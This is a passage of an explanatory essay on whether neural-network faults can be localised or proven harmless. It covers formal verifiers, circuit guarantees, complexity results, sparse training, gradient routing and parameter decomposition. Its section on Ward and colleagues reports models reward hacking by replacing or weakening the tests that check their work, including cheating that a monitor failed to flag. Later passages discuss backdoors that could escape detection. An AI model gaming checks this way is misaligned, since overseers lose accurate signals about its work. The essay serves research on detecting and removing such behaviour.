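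A tighter method expresses each bound as a formula in the original inputs. After two layers, the formula for the first value is u, so the bound is exact. ReLU makes this harder because its graph bends at 0. If a neuron's total z can range from −1 to 3, ReLU(z) is at most 0.75z + 0.75 and at least αz, for any α between 0 and 1. These linear bounds preserve information about how the neuron depends on its inputs, but they are not exact. At z = 0, for example, the upper bound is 0.75, while ReLU gives 0.

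α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, uses lines of this kind. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it works. It first adjusts the lines to make the final bound as tight as possible. If the bound is still too loose, it splits the problem into a case where z is positive and a case where z is negative. ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the gap for that neuron disappears. But each split can double the number of cases, and 30 uncertain neurons could require over a billion. The verifier avoids many of them by discarding a case as soon as its bounds prove it safe.

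How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it is written. Relusplitter, a tool that creates test problems for verifiers, rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 3, ReLU(z) equals z and the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. The expression ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2 has the same value, but it contains two neurons that could each be on or off. Failing to prove a component harmless is therefore weak evidence that it is faulty.

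### What verifiers could do in 2026

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition, whose main track had 3,373 problems with time limits. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108. Many of the problems were fairly easy, since SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, solved 1,551.

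The networks were small compared with language models. One set of problems used 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The largest network, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Llama 3.1 8B has about 58 times as many.

Even small networks can be too hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen tested the verifier α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, it reached no verdict on 2,994 (5%). A wider version of one classifier was more accurate (85.4% instead of 83.5%), but timeouts rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and the share of test images that it provably classified correctly under small changes fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

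Verifiers can be faulty. The organisers counted one incorrect or unsupported result from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, an early prototype with a late bug. They hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check. Many verification methods also assume exact arithmetic, but real chips round their results. A proof about Claude's weights would not have ruled out the compiler fault that made its servers select wrong tokens, because the weights were intact.

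Most of these problems keep the weights fixed and vary the input. If the proof succeeds, the network is safe on those inputs even if it contains a bad weight. To rule out harm from future damage, an engineer would have to let the weights vary too. The latest version of NNV, another of the competing tools, can analyse changes to the weights.

### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied α,β-CROWN to a network's internal components. The heuristic circuit searches described earlier test whether a circuit agrees with the network only on sample inputs, and a small change to one of those inputs may break that agreement. Hadad and colleagues instead require agreement throughout a continuous region.

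Let f_C(z) be the output for input z when only the circuit C runs normally and every other component has a fixed value. They call the circuit input-robust if

|f_C(z) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

where Z contains all the inputs close to a set of examples and δ is the largest difference they allow. To prove this, they combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then ask the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

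This guarantee covers only one choice of values for the other components, such as zero. Their second guarantee, patching robustness, covers many choices. The circuit receives an example x, while the other components take activations a from some other input:

|f_C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every a that an input in Z can produce

This comes closer to proving the other components harmless, because no activations they take in that region can change the output by more than δ on the chosen examples.

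The researchers compared circuits they had checked on samples with circuits they had certified as input-robust. Each component was a neuron in the network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and a convolutional filter in the other networks.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
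| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second to find. All the certified circuits held across the region, but only because the search rejects any circuit that fails the proof, so the failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. The certified circuits were also slightly larger, which suggests that the sampled searches left out components that matter elsewhere in the region.

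Tests of patching robustness gave similar results. Circuits found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages held in 33.3 to 63.3% of cases. Certified circuits again held in all cases but took up to 90 minutes to find. All the models tested were small vision models, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art ones.

### Unnecessary but not harmless

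Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate four of them with a network of six components, where ⊕ stands for XOR:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂

The network combines all six components with XOR. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅. Since v₆ is always 0, the output is x₂. A circuit works if the XOR of its components is also x₂ on every input.

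| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is only locally minimal because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. The circuit v₂, v₄ has no unnecessary parts, but it is twice as large as the circuit containing only v₁.

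None of these guarantees would rule out a component as the source of a fault. All four circuits leave out v₆, which contributes nothing while it works. If it sticks at 1, the network is wrong on every input. Patching robustness wouldn't cover this fault either, because no input makes a working v₆ equal 1. A proof of harmlessness would have to cover every value the fault could produce, including values that never occur in normal operation.

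Stronger kinds of minimality take longer to establish because they require more checks that the circuit still works, and each check may be a slow proof. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, the search puts the components in some order and removes them from the front. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component breaks the circuit. A binary search finds such a point among 1,000 components in about ten checks. Trying to remove each component once takes 1,000 checks, and repeating this until no component can be removed without breaking the circuit could take hundreds of thousands.

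A search that removes one component at a time can get stuck at v₁, v₂, v₃, because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never breaks a working one. Requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees this condition, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that a single input could produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. Real networks may not meet the last requirement. For instance, two neurons that copy the same pixel always have the same activation on a single input, but a mixture can give them different ones.

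Under the same condition, the researchers can also test whether a circuit is as small as possible. They look for small groups of components whose removal breaks every circuit. A working circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum size. Some of their circuits reached that minimum.

### Is the problem hard in principle?

Better software may not remove the difficulty. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for verifying ReLU networks would also provide one for thousands of other problems that researchers believe have none.

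The proof turns a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true (1) and false (0) satisfies them all. On such inputs, the neuron

ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if this condition is broken and 0 otherwise. A network with one such neuron per condition can add up their outputs to count the broken conditions. Adding xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) for each input rules out values between 0 and 1, where this expression is positive. If a total of 0 is the forbidden output, proving the network safe means proving that the formula has no solution. A solution would act like the trigger of a backdoor. One set of competition problems uses a similar design with a single hidden layer, so verification can be this hard without many layers.

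*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends the analysis to circuits. Deciding whether a network contains a circuit of a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input is NP-complete. Requiring the circuit to work on every input makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which researchers believe is harder. Quasi-minimal circuits for one input are easy to find, which may explain why heuristic searches often return circuits that work on the test data but contain unnecessary parts or fail on other inputs.

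Their robustness problem is the closest to proving components harmless. The task is to determine whether the output on a given input stays the same when any group of up to k suspects is removed. This is hard in general but easy with few suspects. One suspect requires two runs of the network, with and without it, and ten require at most 1,024. Checking every possible input as well is feasible only when there are few of them. If an input consists of ten binary values, a complete check of ten suspects takes about a million runs, but even a small image has far too many possible values.

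Adolfi and colleagues proved that most of the hard circuit problems remain hard even when depth and several other features of the network are small. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, found some evidence that greater depth adds to the difficulty. They asked how few input values would have to change to alter a network's answer. This problem is NP-complete even with only a few layers, but a finer analysis suggests that it is harder with 36 layers than with 6.

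These conclusions depend on different unproved assumptions.

| Conclusion | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time algorithm verifies every ReLU network | P ≠ NP |
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves the NP-hard circuit problems | P ≠ NP |
| Circuits for every input are harder to find than circuits for one input | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ |
| Small depth does not make the circuit problems manageable | FPT ≠ W[1] |
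| The input-change problem is harder with 36 layers than with 6 | The W(Maj) hierarchy does not collapse |

FPT contains problems that take a manageable amount of computation when a chosen quantity, such as depth, is small. W[1] is a larger class, and researchers believe some of its problems lack this property. The W(Maj) hierarchy is a related series of classes.

None of these conclusions depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. An OpenAI model refuted it in October 2026 (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", Computational Complexity blog, 2026). According to Aaronson (2026), the new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps for n variables. The saving grows slowly, so when n rises from 1,000 to a million, the exponent grows about 707-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

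P versus NP remains open, so the refutation doesn't affect the results of Katz and colleagues or the NP-hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues. The hypothesis implied that FPT ≠ W[1], so refuting it removes one reason to believe that inequality but doesn't disprove it. The new algorithm won't necessarily speed up the verification of ordinary networks, because translating a network into 3-SAT may require many more variables.

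These results all concern the hardest cases. Trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to verify, and α,β-CROWN's success in the competition suggests that many small ones do.

### Shorter proofs from understanding

An engineer who knows how a network works may be able to use its structure directly in a proof. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that had learned to name the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes infeasible as lists get longer.

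The models worked by paying most attention to the largest number and copying it to the output. A shorter proof can use this by calculating, for each possible largest number, the most attention the smaller numbers could receive, then checking whether the model would still give the right answer. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees.

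The main obstacle was the part of the weights with no known pattern. A short proof must assume the worst about each unexplained part, and these worst cases add up as the proof combines more of the model. Interval bounds grow for much the same reason. Such errors would have more chances to accumulate in a network with many layers, even if its neurons were individually readable.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2025), Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine permutations. Their proof ran about three times as fast as testing every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for a little under half of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee, so trying to write a proof also exposed gaps in researchers' understanding.

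A dormant fault can consist of a wrong answer on a single input, so a guarantee of average accuracy is weaker than a proof that a component is harmless. A proof of 99.9% accuracy on the lists of four numbers would still allow wrong answers on up to 16,777 of them.

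## Can networks be trained so that faults stay in one place?

The main obstacle to short proofs about networks is weights that follow no known pattern. Ordinary training adjusts the weights only to improve the output, regardless of which neurons produce it. Faults may therefore be hard to localise because of the training rather than the layers. Researchers can test this by keeping the layers the same and changing the training method.

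### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is 0. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to 0. They gradually reduced the fraction they kept from all the weights to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. At that sparsity, a neuron that could read from 2,000 coordinates of the residual stream has about two incoming connections, which leaves little opportunity to mix unrelated features.

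The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a comparison model that predicted code equally well but had ordinary, mostly nonzero weights. Both kinds of model are layered transformers, so depth alone can't explain why circuits in ordinary models are so large.

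In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron near the input responds to either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. If the second neuron were stuck at a positive value, the model would close every string with a double mark, and an engineer could trace the failure through those connections.

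Another circuit revealed a flaw that nobody had planted. To decide whether a list is nested, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over all the earlier tokens. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. If the model treats a list as nested when the average exceeds 0.1, it will get the longer one wrong. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete model. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. This is good evidence that a readable circuit can reveal a fault nobody expected, although the researchers had chosen the task first and spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted.

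Individual weights are also easier to interpret in sparse models. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where the predictions changed. They tested each rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied and checking whether this undid the damage. Rules worked reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, which is still a minority but more than the 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

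Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters, but at most 90% of their weights were 0. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps that translate between their activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's answer too. This method might eventually help engineers study models they don't have the resources to retrain, but the results are preliminary.

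### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may also misrepresent the model. An Anthropic fellow replicated the main result on ordinary English in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, where the correct words were "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

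Pruning also found circuits that failed where the model succeeded. In prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the next word should be "him". The search used only prompts where the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

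These results count against the pruning method, but not necessarily against sparse training. An engineer looking for a fault could carefully check every node of such a circuit and still learn little about how the model produces its answers.

Weight sparsity doesn't require labelling a behaviour in advance, so it should also limit the connections available to an unanticipated fault. Gao and colleagues did not test this by planting faults and searching for them. A fault could still spread over several nodes, as some ordinary concepts did in the circuits for harder tasks.

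### Choosing where a behaviour is learned

Gradient routing takes a more direct approach by assigning chosen training examples to chosen parts of the network. In simplified form, each weight w changes by

w ← w − η · m(x) · (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is the step size and m(x) is 1 if example x may change this weight and 0 if it may not. A mixture-of-experts model learns where to send each token, whereas here the researchers decide from labels. Afterwards, they can delete the chosen part and, ideally, the behaviour with it.

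In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in 13 layers. Related words that had not been labelled, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that coordinate. The researchers call this effect absorption.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how absorption could work. Suppose both start at 0 and a + b should equal 1 on any virology text. Labelled virology texts can change only b, so b rises to 1. On a later unlabelled virology text, the sum is already correct, so neither weight changes. Deleting b then removes everything the network learned about virology. If an engineer had instead discarded the labelled texts, the network would have learned virology from the unlabelled ones.

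This method would not confine an unrelated fault. If unlabelled examples teach the network a different bad habit through two new weights, ordinary training raises both to 0.5, so deleting the designated weight leaves half the habit in place.

Deletion can also damage much more than its target. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with a little ordinary training, then retrained it on two relevant documents to try to restore its knowledge of biology. The loss remained 0.18 higher than before on biology and 0.03 higher on ordinary text, so the lasting effect was more selective than the initial one.

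### Mislabelled data and retraining

Selective gradient masking, a successor to gradient routing, also trains the network to work without the designated part. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, treat training data in one of three ways.

| Training data | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that may change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as the target topic | All | Designated weights only |
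| Confidently labelled as something else | All except the designated weights | All except the designated weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All | All |

In one test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine its knowledge of Spanish to designated weights. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled and then deleted those weights after training, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. The equivalent of about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest in this comparison was very small.

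They then removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. For the same performance on general topics, their model did worse on biology than models trained on filtered data. It took 350 steps of retraining to restore its performance on biology, compared with 50 for RMU, an unlearning method applied after training. A model trained on data without biology and related subjects also took 350 steps. Masking increased the computing power needed to learn general topics by about 5%.

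*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended gradient routing to models with up to 5 billion parameters, using separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its topic out of the training data. When only half the data was labelled, 800-million-parameter models kept most of their ability to predict the forbidden topics after removal. These models predicted the topics as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when harmful and useful abilities overlap heavily.

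In most of these experiments, researchers labelled at least part of the knowledge they wanted to confine in advance. The experiments show that a layered network can keep a capability in a known place, but an engineer who could label every example of a fault would already know its symptom.

### Confining cheating that a monitor misses

The best test of less predictable faults comes from Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by doing something its developers did not intend. They designed training tasks that made reward hacking possible and used a monitor that recognised only some forms of it.

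In one task, an 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return the test that checked its answer. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which a monitor detected, or by removing a rule from the test, which the monitor did not detect. When the researchers penalised the cheating that the monitor flagged, the model switched to removing the rule in about 26% of its attempts.

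Ward and colleagues then added two sets of new neurons to the model. Flagged attempts could change only the "forget" set, while unflagged ones could change both. The researchers did not penalise cheating, so training did not reward the model for hiding it. With both sets in place, the model cheated by replacing the test in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the forget set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of problems the model solved without cheating was about 16 percentage points higher than before this training. When they repeated the experiment without this routing, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts.

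But the model hardly used the undetected methods during this training, probably because the detected one already earned a full score. The experiment therefore prevented undetected cheating without showing that routing could confine it. Six simpler tasks with a 135-million-parameter model provide better evidence, because undetected cheating did appear in some of them. In one, the model earned extra points for adding words such as "actually" and "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor missed "indeed". Deleting the forget set greatly reduced both flagged and unflagged cheating. However, part of the training in these tasks also penalised flagged cheating with the forget set switched off.

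"Indeed" is very similar to the words the monitor flagged, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when undetected cheating is less similar to the detected kind. They also found only weak evidence that absorption caused the improvement. In Shilov and colleagues' experiments, unlabelled Spanish mainly changed the designated weights, but Ward and colleagues did not see such a clear separation. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a backdoor or a damaged weight to end up in the forget set if it is unrelated to anything the monitor flags.

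### Taking apart a finished network

Parameter decomposition tests whether ordinary training, left unchanged, has already produced separate mechanisms that examining individual neurons and attention heads doesn't reveal. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) proposes splitting all of a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. As few components as possible should matter for any one input, and each should be simple.

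In that first method, every component was as large as the whole network, which required too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaces them with smaller pieces of individual weight matrices:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far its input points along the direction V_c, then multiplies U_c by that amount. If V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 3), the input (2, 5) produces (0, 6). The input (0, 5) produces nothing, so the piece isn't needed for that input. Another change, according to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that the newer method learns to estimate how important each piece is on each input, whereas the older one kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring components.

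Removing all the apparently unnecessary pieces together is not a sufficient test, because two of them may cancel each other out, as v₂ and v₃ did in the six-component XOR network, and a fault in just one would still change the output. Such cancellation may also explain how pruning found a circuit for the nonsense task.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for the combination of component removals that changes the network's output most. Each component has an estimated importance g between 0 and 1, and the search can multiply the component by any number from g to 1. A component with an importance of 0 can therefore be partly or fully removed, while one with an importance of 1 stays unchanged. Training adjusts the components and their importance scores so that even the worst combination changes the output as little as possible. This comes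 closer than ordinary ablation to proving a component harmless, but it only tests what happens when components are weakened, and a faulty one could also grow or change sign.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of only 205 mattered at each token. When they allowed more pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders used more features as their capacity grew. Some attention mechanisms spanned several heads. For example, one pair of pieces directed attention to recent tokens in several heads, so an engineer who tested the heads separately could miss the combined effect of a fault in that pair.

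The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the important pieces running, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. The damaging removals found by a short search changed the predictions moderately, with a divergence of 0.83, where 0 means no change, but those found by a search eight times as long raised the divergence to 25.3. Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete resistance to such searches desirable, but the second result means an engineer can't yet treat a low importance score as a guarantee.

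Results are more encouraging in toy networks whose mechanisms researchers knew in advance. Parameter decomposition recovered these mechanisms even when they overlapped or did not match individual neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues also used their decomposition to manually edit part of the language model's mechanism for predicting emotions. These tests covered normal mechanisms rather than planted faults.

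Parameter decomposition needs no label for a fault, but it needs inputs on which the fault matters. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the text used for the decomposition, the backdoor's weights will seem unimportant on every input. They could then end up in the remainder, the part of each weight matrix that the pieces don't reproduce and that the method always treats as unimportant. Researchers could test this by planting a backdoor and checking whether it appears in a piece or in the remainder.
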